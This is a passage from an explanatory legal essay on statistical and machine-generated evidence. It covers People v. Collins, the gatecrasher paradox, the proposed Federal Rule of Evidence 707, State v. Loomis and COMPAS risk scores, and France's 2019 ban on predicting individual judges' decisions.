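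The appeal judges found no evidence for any of the six numbers. The instructor had said that he could not assign a probability to a car being yellow. No one had shown that the six characteristics were independent either, and some plainly overlap. Suppose one man in ten has a beard, and nine out of ten bearded men have a moustache. Then 9 per cent of men have both, while the prosecutor's multiplication gives 2.5 per cent.

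Justice Raymond Sullivan, who wrote the opinion, thought the method would have been misguided even with accurate figures. No formula could allow for the chance that Bass was mistaken or that the driver wore a false beard. Even if the description was right, the calculation showed only how rarely a random couple would match it. That differs from the chance that a matching couple is innocent, which depends on how many other couples also match. Confusing the two is known as the prosecutor's fallacy.

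### How likely was a second couple?

In an appendix, Sullivan accepted the prosecutor's figure and worked out what followed from it. Let *p* be the probability that a random couple fits the description, and *N* the number of couples who might have been in the area. If *p* is 1 in 12 million and *N* is 12 million, the results are very close to simple expressions in *e*, the mathematical constant of about 2.718:

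- No couple matches: (1 − *p*)^*N* ≈ 1/*e* ≈ 0.368
- Exactly one couple matches: *N* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1) ≈ 1/*e* ≈ 0.368
- At least one couple matches: 1 − 1/*e* ≈ 0.632
- At least two couples match: 1 − 2/*e* ≈ 0.264

The witnesses had seen one such couple, so at least one existed. Given that, the chance of a second matching couple is (1 − 2/*e*) ÷ (1 − 1/*e*), or about 0.42. Sullivan compared convicting the Collinses on this evidence to convicting a man because a witness saw either him or his twin commit the crime.

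Statisticians, among them William Fairley and Frederick Mosteller, later examined this model. Its result depends heavily on *N*, the number of possible couples, which the court admitted nobody could determine. With two million couples instead of 12 million, the chance of a second match falls to about 8 per cent. Los Angeles County had about six million residents at the 1960 census, so 12 million couples is a high figure, although the court pointed out that one person might belong to several possible couples.

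The main point does not depend on the exact percentage. If 12 million couples were equally likely to have committed the robbery, about one innocent couple would match the description by chance, in addition to the guilty pair. On the description alone, the probability that a particular matching couple was guilty would be about one in two. Other evidence, such as Malcolm's flight from the police, might raise that probability a good deal. But that evidence would have to supply nearly all the proof that the prosecutor claimed to get from his multiplication.

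The court did not ban mathematics from trials, but it warned that this "veritable sorcerer in our computerized society" must not cast a spell over jurors. Experts now routinely give juries DNA match probabilities based on measured frequencies of genetic markers. The prosecutor in *Collins* had made up his figures, so the case leaves open what a court should do when the figures are sound.

### The gatecrasher problem

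The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen supplied such a case in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 paid and 501 climbed over the fence. The organisers issued no tickets, so they cannot tell who paid. They sue one spectator, chosen at random, for the price of admission. The probability that he gatecrashed is 50.1 per cent, which seems to meet the civil standard of "more likely than not". But the organisers would win against all 1,000 spectators on the same evidence, and could then collect a second payment from the 499 who had already paid.

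Cohen thought this outcome absurd and concluded that legal proof does not follow the ordinary mathematics of probability. On his account, a claimant proves a case with evidence that rules out other explanations, and the proof grows stronger as the claim survives more tests. Even a witness with poor eyesight who saw this particular spectator on the fence would provide such a test, but the attendance figures do not.

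Judith Jarvis Thomson explained the difference in terms of causation. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), she argued that evidence against a particular person should have a suitable causal connection to what that person did. If a witness says she saw the spectator climb the fence, she may well be saying so because he climbed it. His conduct does not explain the count of 501 gatecrashers in a comparable way, because without him the count would still have been 500.

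In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher used a related test, sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. A finding based on attendance figures is not sensitive, because the court would reach the same conclusion about a spectator who had paid. They thought courts should value sensitivity for its effect on behaviour, not for its own sake. If the organisers can win against anybody in the stadium, a spectator gains nothing in court by paying at the gate.

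Charles Nesson was more concerned with how the public understands a verdict. He argued in *The Evidence or the Event?* (1985) that people learn what the law forbids partly from verdicts they can accept as statements about what happened, and that they will hear a judgment based only on the attendance figures as a statement about odds. Critics can fairly answer that his argument favours verdicts that look certain over verdicts that are more often right.

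Laurence Tribe had raised broader objections in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), which responded to a proposal by Fairley and the lawyer Michael Finkelstein. They wanted experts to show jurors how a statistic should change an initial estimate of guilt. A juror who put the probability of guilt at 25 per cent, and then learned that a palm print on the weapon matched the defendant's and that only one person in a thousand had such a print, would raise the estimate to 99.7 per cent. Tribe feared that jurors would give too much weight to the one piece of evidence that came with a number. He also thought that asking jurors to start with a probability of guilt was hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence. He objected, too, to juries convicting while acknowledging a measured doubt, as the prosecutor in *Collins* had asked the jurors to do when he told them that an innocent person might occasionally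 be convicted.

### The case for proof by probability

Those who accept proof by probability start by counting mistakes. If the organisers sued every spectator, a court that always found for them would make 499 mistakes, and a court that always dismissed the claim would make 501. The difference is small because the probability in the example is barely above a half. If it were 90 per cent, dismissing every claim would produce 900 mistakes, compared with 100 if the court always found for the organisers, and the people who bore the loss could reasonably ask what principle justified the extra mistakes.

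They also argue that all evidence is probabilistic. An eyewitness who is right 70 per cent of the time gives a court less reason to find against someone than a 90 per cent statistic does, although her testimony feels more personal. Courts already accept some cases that rest almost entirely on a statistical match. In *R v Tsekiri* (2017), England's Court of Appeal held that a jury may consider a case based solely on the defendant's DNA on an article left at the scene. Thomson can accept that result because a person's presence causes his DNA to be there, and Enoch and his co-writers can accept it because the sample would probably not have matched an innocent man. DNA cases therefore do less to settle the dispute than they appear to.

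In *The Paradox of the Gatecrasher and Other Stories* (1979), David Kaye still treats proof as a matter of probability, but denies that the probability in the gatecrasher problem should be 50.1 per cent. Organisers who sue a man normally have other evidence about him. If they offer only the attendance figures, a court may suspect that the missing evidence would not have helped them and lower its estimate. This answer works well for ordinary lawsuits, but it does not help if everyone agrees that no other evidence could exist.

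Mock jurors seem to share the philosophers' reluctance to find liability on statistics alone. Gary Wells, in *Naked Statistical Evidence of Liability* (1992), asked people to decide whether a bus company was liable for killing a dog. Some learned that the company ran 80 per cent of the buses on the road. Others learned that an official had identified the company's bus from tyre tracks, using a technique that was right 80 per cent of the time. Both groups put the probability that the company's bus had killed the dog at about 80 per cent, but the group given the tyre-track evidence was much more willing to hold the company liable.

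### What "97 per cent likely guilty" would mean

Suppose an AI system reads the file in Daniel Reed's robbery case and reports that he is 97 per cent likely to be guilty. After *Collins*, somebody would have to show where the number came from. The developer would need evidence that about 97 in every 100 defendants with this score really were guilty. Such evidence is hard to get because past verdicts show only what juries decided. Cases in which later evidence settled who committed the crime are much rarer and may not resemble Reed's.

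A supporter of proof by probability who was satisfied on this point would compare the 97 per cent with the certainty that a criminal conviction requires. American courts generally refuse to put a number on that certainty. If it were 95 per cent, the report alone would justify convicting Reed, and about three in every hundred people convicted on such reports would be innocent. The supporter would also ask what evidence the system had used. If its figure already included the clerk's identification, jurors who added her testimony to the report would count her evidence twice.

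Whether the number passes Thomson's test or the sensitivity test depends on what information the system used. If the system compared Reed's face with the security video, the number depended partly on who was in the shop, and it would probably have been lower if someone else had committed the robbery. If the system relied on his age, address and old theft conviction, it would have produced nearly the same number had he been innocent. A system may well combine both kinds of information in ways that its developer cannot separate, and then nobody can say whether the number passes either test.

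For Cohen, proof depends on which other explanations the evidence excludes. From a percentage alone, Reed's lawyer cannot tell whether the system discounted his sister's alibi, or why. Software also makes Nesson's worry more practical, because after the conviction a developer might release a new version that scores the same file at 88 per cent. Tribe's objection would apply even to a better system, since the jurors would still be convicting with an exact figure for their doubt in front of them.

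Wells's result suggests that wording could matter too. A system that states "the man in the video is Reed", and is right 97 per cent of the time, might persuade more jurors than one that reports a 97 per cent probability, but that would not make its evidence better.

American judges would probably not admit a report on guilt, because they generally stop witnesses from telling jurors that the defendant is guilty. They admit narrower conclusions, such as whether two DNA samples match. The rules for admitting these conclusions are much less clear when a party offers the software's output without an expert to explain it.

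### The gap that Rule 707 was meant to fill

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, an expert may testify only if the judge finds it more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, rests on enough facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. The rule covers an expert who relies on AI. But a party might instead ask a technician to print out the result of a facial-recognition search, even though the technician merely "pressed the button", as Judge Jesse Furman puts it in his *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). Or the party might submit the output with a certificate identifying the system that produced it. The certificate would establish that the printout is authentic, but not whether the system is reliable.

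Furman chairs the committee of judges and lawyers that drafts evidence rules for the federal courts. The committee's proposed Rule 707 applied to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert and that would count as expert testimony if it came from a witness. The judge could admit the evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The rule exempted simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers and scales. *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, in the National Law Review, cites an AI diagnostic report concluding that a doctor missed a diagnosis as the committee's example of evidence the rule would cover.

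Police use Cellebrite software to copy the contents of phones, and a plain copy may not need an expert. But if the software also analyses the messages and identifies the owner's key contacts, it is doing what an analyst would otherwise do. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, told the committee in May 2026 that a judge can currently admit such a conclusion through an ordinary witness without Rule 702 scrutiny.

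### Objections and a redraft

The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the rule for comment, with the Justice Department opposed. It had received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Furman reported that three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

Many critics thought the rule covered too much. The American Association for Justice, which represents claimants' lawyers, argued that it could catch location data and surveillance footage that courts already routinely admit. Others said it was unclear which scientific instruments counted as simple. Critics also complained that a poor litigant might struggle to pay someone to examine a complex system. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, supported the rule's aim but predicted that its wording would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence.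 According to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), the American Bar Association called the rule redundant.

The Justice Department argued that the problem had not yet appeared in court. One hearing witness had searched the case law and found no attempt to offer generative AI conclusions without an expert (U.S. Courts, 2026). But Nicole Owens, a federal public defender from Idaho, told the committee that defenders were already seeing such evidence. Both accounts can be true, because many rulings on evidence never appear in published opinions, and the rule also covers older technology such as facial recognition. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule because it would stop parties from using AI to avoid the checks that apply to human experts.

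The committee's reporter, who drafts its proposals, prepared three revised versions in response to the comments. One required an expert to establish that the system was reliable, and another also required an expert at trial. Committee members preferred the remaining version, which took a middle course.

| | Version published in 2025 | Preferred redraft, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated evidence" | Products of "artificial intelligence", as a 2020 statute defines it |
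| Test | Rule 702's requirements, by cross-reference | The same four requirements, written out |
| Expert | No express requirement | Ordinarily needed to show reliability, but other proof may suffice in exceptional cases |
| Notice to the other side | Not in the text | Required |
| Exemption | Simple scientific instruments | Facts that a judge may accept without proof, such as distances from Google Maps |

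Under the explanatory note to the redraft, if nobody can explain how a system produced its answer, the judge should usually find that its reliability has not been shown. But the party offering the answer can overcome this with an expert who describes how the developer trained the system and validation studies that show a low error rate. Strong enough evidence of reliability can therefore replace an explanation, an issue close to the one in the gatecrasher debate. The note also tells judges to consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, and whether independent evaluators have had access to the system.

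### A rule on hold

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend action on Rule 707 and agreed unanimously to return to the preferred redraft in the autumn, with advice from technologists and practising lawyers. The redraft's changes were large enough to require a new round of public comment. The Standing Committee, which supervises the drafting committees, met on 3 and 4 June, and National Law Review reports that it sent the rule back for revision and further study. Furman had not asked the Standing Committee to approve the rule, so this decision did not change the rule's status.

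The drafting committee held its expert panels in Boston on 15 October. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the speakers struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software, a distinction the rule depends on. They also discussed a separate draft rule on deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or other items that a party presents as genuine. Under that draft, a party who produced evidence of fabrication could make the other side prove that the item was more likely than not authentic. The committee appeared split. Only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had ever faced a deepfake challenge.

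*Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported in early November that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules. Even if they change course, a rule will take years. The committee expected a draft published in the summer of 2026 to take effect no earlier than December 2028, so one published a year later would probably not take effect until the end of 2029. Until then, federal judges must decide these disputes under the existing rules.

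### Why a machine is hard to cross-examine

Courts usually exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true, because nobody can question the person who made it. The Sixth Amendment also gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. A lawyer can ask a witness how good the light was or whether she had been offered a deal, and the jury can watch her answer. Software has no memory of the event to test in this way. A language model can answer a lawyer's questions, but its explanation of an earlier answer may not describe the process that produced that answer.

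Roth argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that the law should treat some machine outputs as claims whose credibility needs testing. A programmer may have built in a mistaken assumption, or an operator may have entered the wrong data. She cited a murder prosecution in upstate New York in which two competing programs gave different results for the same DNA evidence. She proposed remedies including access to the system before trial and disclosure of its earlier inconsistent results. A defence expert with access could change one input and see whether the answer changed, which may reveal more than questioning the operator.

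The Supreme Court's *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) shows how much stronger the protection is when a human analyst is missing. Arizona tried Jason Smith for drug offences after the analyst who had tested the seized substances left the state laboratory. Another analyst testified in her place, giving his own opinion based on her notes and report. The Court held that when an expert repeats an absent analyst's statements to support his opinion, and they support it only if true, the prosecution is using them for their truth. It left the state courts to decide whether the statements were "testimonial", roughly meaning made for use in a prosecution. If they were, Smith had a right to question the analyst who made them.

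Federal appeal courts have generally refused to extend this protection to machines. In *United States v. Washington* (2007), one held that the raw data from a blood-testing machine were not statements by the laboratory's technicians. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), another held that a location marker that Google Earth placed automatically was not hearsay, because no person had made the statement. These decisions make sense for a simple instrument reading but become harder to defend as software takes over the analyst's judgment. A state laboratory that replaced its analyst with an AI system might remove the person whom *Smith* entitles the defendant to question.

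The preferred redraft of Rule 707 would leave part of this problem unsolved, because a judge could require an expert at a pretrial hearing and then let the jury see the output with no expert present. In its submission *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the group Lawyers for Civil Justice asked whether anyone could meaningfully test such evidence at trial. The redraft's note concedes that the lack of cross-examination "is a concern" and suggests telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable simply because a machine produced it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) had tentatively approved that idea the previous November.

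Requiring an expert at trial would help only if the other side knew what to ask. In *Collins* the mathematics instructor testified in person, and the defence lawyer objected that his evidence rested on unfounded assumptions. The trial judge admitted it anyway. More than three years later, an appeal court showed that the prosecutor's own figures implied a substantial chance that a second couple matched the description.

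## State v. Loomis and due process when a judge sees a risk score

The rules of evidence largely don't apply at sentencing, so a judge may consider a risk score that no expert has defended in court. The main constitutional limit is due process, and the leading American decision on how it applies to these scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Loomis* (2016). The justices unanimously upheld Loomis's sentence, largely because the sentencing judge had been free to disregard the score and said it had made no difference.

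### A guilty plea and three bars on a chart

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, alleged that Eric Loomis was the driver in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences, including recklessly endangering safety and possessing a firearm as a convicted felon. Loomis said he had driven the car only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three but had them "read in", which in Wisconsin lets the judge consider them at sentencing.

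Judge Scott Horne ordered a background report on Loomis that included an assessment from COMPAS, a program the company Northpointe designed to help corrections staff decide where to place offenders and how to supervise and treat them. COMPAS uses an offender's criminal file and an interview to compare him with a larger group of people. It prints three bars, each on a scale of one to ten, for the risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently. Loomis scored high on all three. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender goes to prison, but the prosecutor urged Horne to use them in choosing the sentence.

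Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under earlier supervision, and the risk assessment. He imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision, well below the maximum of seventeen and a half years.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that a judge who sees a COMPAS chart does not even know whether the program compared the defendant with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Horne denied the request and said he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without COMPAS.

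### Accuracy, individual treatment and gender

Loomis first argued that he could not check whether the score was accurate, because Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret and would not disclose how COMPAS weighed each factor. The Wisconsin Supreme Court answered that he could still check the information used to produce the score. His report listed 21 questions and answers, which showed, for example, that he had twelve earlier arrests and had returned to custody at least five times while on parole. He could correct any errors and argue that other facts made the score misleading.

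This answer covers only some of the possible mistakes. Suppose a similar report on Daniel Reed, the convicted robber in the earlier example, lists twelve arrests when he has only two. His lawyer can correct the number, but cannot tell whether the correction should lower his score from eight to four or leave it at eight. The lawyer also has no way to find out whether the program gives too much weight to arrests.

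Loomis also argued that using COMPAS violated his right to an individualised sentence, because it predicts how groups behave. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledged that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a poor supervision record would get a medium or high violence score even if he had never committed a violent offence. The department expected staff to disagree with the program in about 10 per cent of cases. The justices agreed that a sentence determined by the score would raise a due process problem, but thought a judge who weighed the score with other facts would have more information about the individual. Their reasoning is easier to accept at sentencing than it would be at trial, because a judge who estimates future risk without a score also has to generalise from what other offenders have done.

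Loomis's last claim was that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it compared men with men and women with women. The court could not determine who was right because the method was secret. It held that using gender made the scores more accurate either way, and that Loomis had not proved that Horne relied on gender in choosing the sentence. Loomis had not brought a claim under the Equal Protection Clause, so the decision does not settle whether a gender-based score would survive one. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), despite statistics about young men's drinking, the U.S. Supreme Court had used that clause to strike down an Oklahoma law that set a higher beer-buying age for men.

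### A score the judge may ignore

The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, setting the conditions of supervision, or assessing whether someone could live safely in the community. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison an offender or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the determinative factor in whether community supervision would be safe. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any background report with a COMPAS score must state these limits and include five written cautions:

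- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the program weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- The program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
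- Northpointe developed COMPAS for the corrections department, not for sentencing.

The court expected officials to update the cautions as research progressed. Horne had not seen the full list when he sentenced Loomis, but the justices said it existed partly to stop judges from giving a score too much weight. They found that he had given Loomis's score "little or no weight", so the missing warnings did not matter. The same finding largely resolved Loomis's complaint about the secret formula.

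Horne told Loomis at sentencing that the risk assessment was one reason for ruling out probation. He later said it had made no difference. That statement has some advantage over the predictions in *Sullivan v. Louisiana*, which were guesses about what a jury would do, because Horne was describing his own decision. But people do not always know what influenced them, and he was defending a sentence he had already imposed.

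The limits are also hard to apply. A judge may use the score to help assess whether a defendant would be safe on probation, but not to decide whether he goes to prison. For someone like Loomis, these are nearly the same decision. A judge who chose prison because of the score could usually write an explanation based on the defendant's record that complied with the rule.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also criticised her colleagues for refusing a brief from Northpointe, writing that the court "needed all the help it could get" after lawyers for both sides had struggled to explain how COMPAS worked.

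### Mathews and the cost of another safeguard

American courts often decide what procedure is due by applying the three factors in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976): the private interest at stake, the risk of error under the existing procedure together with the probable value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. The Court held that the government could stop George Eldridge's disability benefits without first giving him a hearing. A person who won at a later hearing would receive all the missed payments. The Wisconsin justices did not work through these factors in *Loomis*, but they are useful for examining a secret risk score.

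Loomis's private interest was his liberty, and years in prison cannot be repaid the way Eldridge's benefits could. Loomis's guilty plea meant he had no right to any particular sentence below the maximum, but he still had an interest in a fair process for choosing it.

The risk of error depends on how well COMPAS predicts reoffending and how much the judge relies on it. In a 2010 California study, COMPAS's general scale scored 0.70 on a common measure of accuracy. This means that, given one person who reoffended and one who did not, the program would score the reoffender higher about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The violence scale scored below 0.70. An earlier California review had found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners, while a New York study found its accuracy satisfactory.

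Disclosing the formula would let a defence expert recalculate the score and look for questionable weights, but it would not show how often people with that score reoffend. To learn that, researchers would have to follow a group of Wisconsin offenders and compare their scores with whether they reoffended. Such a study would probably be more useful to most defendants than the formula. If the judge truly ignored the score, the formula, the study and the score itself would all have little value.

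The government wants useful information at a reasonable cost, but secrecy mainly serves Northpointe, whose product Wisconsin chose as its statewide tool in 2012. The state could have made access for defence experts a condition of the contract, or a judge could have let an expert inspect the formula under a confidentiality order. Abrahamson also cited research in which a model using only four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did, which suggests that the state has little reason to insist on a secret formula.

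On balance, the *Mathews* factors favour at least confidential access when a judge gives the score real weight. But a court might not apply them. In *Medina v. California* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court held that *Mathews* is not the general test for state rules of criminal procedure, and that courts should ask whether a rule offends a fundamental principle of justice, which is a harder test for a defendant to meet.

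### Gardner and information that nobody can explain

Loomis relied more directly on the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gardner v. Florida* (1977). A jury had convicted Gardner of murdering his wife and recommended a life sentence. The trial judge sentenced him to death after reading a background report that included a confidential section his lawyer never saw. Three justices concluded that this denied him due process because he had no opportunity "to deny or explain" the information. Other justices agreed on different grounds that the sentence could not stand. The three justices rejected Florida's argument that judges could be trusted to use secret information responsibly, because a judge needs to hear lawyers argue about what the facts mean.

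*Gardner* was a death-penalty case, but a Wisconsin appeals court had already applied its reasoning to lesser sentences. The Wisconsin Supreme Court distinguished *Gardner* because Loomis had the same copy of the COMPAS report as Horne. Unlike Gardner, who could not know what to answer, Loomis knew his score and most of the objections he might raise to it.

The secrecy in *Loomis* was different because Horne did not know how the program worked either. He therefore did not have the unfair advantage of knowing more than the defendant, but neither of them could test the score. *Gardner* also required the full report to go to the appeal court so that its judges could see the basis for a death sentence, whereas the appeal judges in *Loomis* had the same unexplained bars as everyone else.

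### Must the person who decides also hear?

A judge who receives machine advice may depend on it to understand the evidence. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a similar reliance on staff. The Secretary of Agriculture had set maximum fees for livestock sellers at the Kansas City stockyards. The sellers alleged that he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence and had only talked to his employees. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear," and the Court held that, if the allegation was true, the sellers had not received the "full hearing" the statute promised.

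He used "hear" to mean considering the evidence, which a decision-maker can do by reading it. Assistants could take, sift and analyse testimony. By analogy, a judge may use an AI timeline of the case, as Xavier Rodriguez does in Texas, as long as the judge also weighs the evidence behind it. A judge who reads only an AI summary would be doing much the same as what the sellers said the Secretary did.

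When the case returned to the U.S. Supreme Court, the justices struck down the fee order in *Morgan v. United States* (1938). By then the Secretary had testified that he had looked at parts of the record and read the sellers' written arguments. The remaining problem was that he had adopted findings prepared by the government's side without giving the sellers a fair chance to answer them. A party who never sees an AI system's draft findings could make a similar complaint. It would be hard to prove, because in a later round of the same dispute, in 1941, the justices said courts should not question officials about how they reached a decision.

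The U.S. Supreme Court relaxed the principle in *United States v. Raddatz* (1980), where a district judge adopted a magistrate judge's recommendation about a confession without hearing the witnesses. Raddatz said federal agents had promised to have a gun charge dismissed if he cooperated, and the agents denied it. He argued that due process did not allow the judge to decide from a transcript who was lying.

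Five justices disagreed. They applied the *Mathews* factors and reasoned that less was at stake in a hearing about evidence than in a trial. Justice Blackmun saw the district judge as a second check on the magistrate judge, who had already heard the witnesses. Justice Powell thought that due process required a new hearing when the outcome depended on whom to believe.

The *Raddatz* majority also warned that it might be unconstitutional for a district judge to reject a magistrate judge's view of the witnesses without hearing them. Most federal appeals courts now require a new hearing before a judge departs from findings that favoured the defendant, according to an opinion by Judge Bea on Leagle. So under *Raddatz* a judge can accept a recommendation more easily than reject it. A risk score should be easier to reject, because COMPAS output includes no first-hand assessment of witnesses for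 the judge to lose, and *Loomis* requires that the judge be free to reject it.

### What a warning leaves out

The *Harvard Law Review* argued in 2017 that the *Loomis* warnings would do little to make judges sceptical. The warnings don't indicate how strong the criticisms are, and judges often lack the knowledge to work this out themselves. Rane (2025), in *Position*, likewise asks how a judge can rule intelligently on a system without understanding it.

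The warning about race is hard for a judge to apply. Journalists at ProPublica studied about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk much more often than it did white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis. Suppose Reed is Black and has a score of eight. A judge who reads the warning still doesn't know whether eight is too high for him or by how much. One judge might ignore the score, while another might treat it as accurate because the warning mentions only "questions".

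Abrahamson's proposal would make judges record their reasoning, which would help an appeal court see how they had used the risk score. But judges cannot assess a tool's weaknesses on the record without information about them. Experiments can test whether judges correct bad machine advice, and the Wisconsin justices cited none.

### Interpretable models

Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke, proposes replacing secret or inscrutable systems with interpretable ones. Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026) presents his argument that people cannot have meaningful notice or a chance to respond if the government uses a "black box". An interpretable, or "glass box", model shows which factors it uses and how much each counts. Garrett developed the argument with Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke, and says interpretable models perform as well as opaque ones.

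For example, a risk tool might add two points if a defendant is under 25, one for each arrest in the past three years and one for a missed court date. If a defendant named Reed has six points, and one was added for another man's arrest, his lawyer can show that the correct score is five. If the state also publishes how many people with five points were arrested again, the judge can see what the correct score means. The lawyer could also argue that a missed court date should not count against someone who was in hospital.

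This would meet much of Loomis's first objection but not his second, because the points would still come from data about other people. It might strengthen his third, since a tool that openly added a point for being male would be easy to challenge on equal protection grounds.

Openness and simplicity are separate requirements. Rane points out that even a simple formula cannot be examined if its owner keeps it secret, and that people without technical training may misread a public one. A factor such as postcode can also stand in for race. Disclosure may not be enough for a large neural network, because its many internal calculations have no obvious individual meaning and even its developers often cannot say why it produced a particular answer. Rane therefore concludes that current AI should not make decisions that require due process.

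Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, ask whether courts should accept a plausible explanation that may not match how a system reached its answer, and whether they should prefer an interpretable system that is less accurate. Their answer depends on why a person should be able to challenge a decision. A large loss of accuracy would be hard to justify if the purpose is only to correct errors, but some loss may be acceptable if it is also to treat the person with respect. With risk scores, courts may not have to choose between accuracy and interpretability, given how well the four-fact model did against COMPAS.

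### Courts since Loomis

The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, which left the Wisconsin ruling in place without endorsing it. The same year, in *State v. Walls*, a Kansas appeals court held that a trial judge violated due process by using a risk assessment to set probation terms without letting the defendant see all of it. That decision is consistent with *Loomis*, because Loomis had seen his answers and scores. In *State v. Gordon* (2018), Iowa's highest court did not decide the due process question because the defendant had not raised it before the sentencing judge.

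Outside sentencing, some courts have required more disclosure. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), Idaho used a formula to cut the support budgets of adults with developmental disabilities. Rane recounts that the state based the formula on only 733 records and estimated that it would give 15 per cent of people too little money. A federal court rejected the state's trade secrecy claim and held that the notices did not explain the cuts well enough for people to challenge them. The formula produced the budget figure itself, so its effect was much more direct than the one Horne attributed to COMPAS.

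Facial recognition has raised the same issue in criminal investigations. Software matched Francisco Arteaga's image to security footage of a robbery, and a court ordered prosecutors to give him details of how the program was designed, how it operated and what database it searched. Duke Law reports that he spent nearly four years in jail before trial while he fought for this information.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people have a right to an explanation of how an automated decision about them was made. The case began when a phone company refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. A Wisconsin judge could have ordered roughly the same compromise for COMPAS.

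As Metikoš and van Domselaar explain, this right covers only fully automated decisions, so it would not help a defendant whose judge had merely considered a score. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers systems that assist judges. It entitles the affected person to a meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. A judge in Horne's position would have to explain what part the score had played, even if it had played none.

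## France's ban on profiling judges and the accuracy of court forecasts

In 2019, France made it a crime to use judges' names to predict their decisions. Lawyers can make such predictions with statistics similar to those COMPAS uses to estimate what a defendant will do. French legislators worried that these forecasts could do harm, whether or not they were accurate. Accuracy matters more to anyone who wants a forecast to replace a court's decision, and published scores often overstate it.

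### What Article 33 forbids

A law of October 2016 required French courts to publish their decisions online free of charge. The state had previously published only a selection. Parliament then had to decide which names to include. The Senate wanted to prevent any risk of judges being identified. The National Assembly chose to remove the names of parties and other private individuals but keep those of judges, unless publishing a name would endanger someone's safety or privacy.

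Deputies then restricted what readers could do with the names. *Amendement N° 1425* (Terlier, Forteza and colleagues, 2018) proposed the rule, which became part of Article 33 of Law 2019-222. It bans anyone from reusing the identity data of *magistrats* (judges and prosecutors) or court clerks if the purpose or effect is to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their real or supposed professional practices. Offenders face up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000, the same penalties as for collecting personal data unlawfully.

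A company may still use past judgments to estimate how much compensation a dismissed worker in Lyon is likely to receive, as long as it doesn't use the judge's name in the calculation. But because the ban covers "purpose or effect", it also applies to a sociologist who compares the sentences of named judges for non-commercial research. Replacing the names with letters might not protect her, since she would first have to use the names to sort the decisions.

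### Pressure on judges and choice of court

Terlier and colleagues wanted to prevent rankings that label one judge harsher than another, or more likely to side with women than with men. The Constitutional Council, which can review French laws before they take effect, upheld the rule on 21 March 2019. Its decision appears in the Conseil d’Etat's *Concours interne de recrutement d’attachés d’administration de l’Etat* (2021), a recruitment exam for France's highest administrative court. The Council reasoned that profiling judges could lead to pressure on them and to litigants choosing a court for its judges, which would distort the working of justice.

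According to *France Bans Analytics of Judges’ Decisions*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the Council also had to consider whether the ban would make case law harder to understand and litigants less equal. It answered briefly that the ban drew no unjustified distinction between litigants and preserved the balance between the parties, but it did not discuss what the public might lose.

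The Union syndicale des magistrats (2025), the largest judges' union, describes this pressure in more detail. A parent confronted one judge at her son's school and all but ordered her to justify an acquittal. Another judge faced complaints about her immigration rulings while on holiday. However, the school incident followed press coverage that named the judge, and Article 33 does not restrict such coverage.

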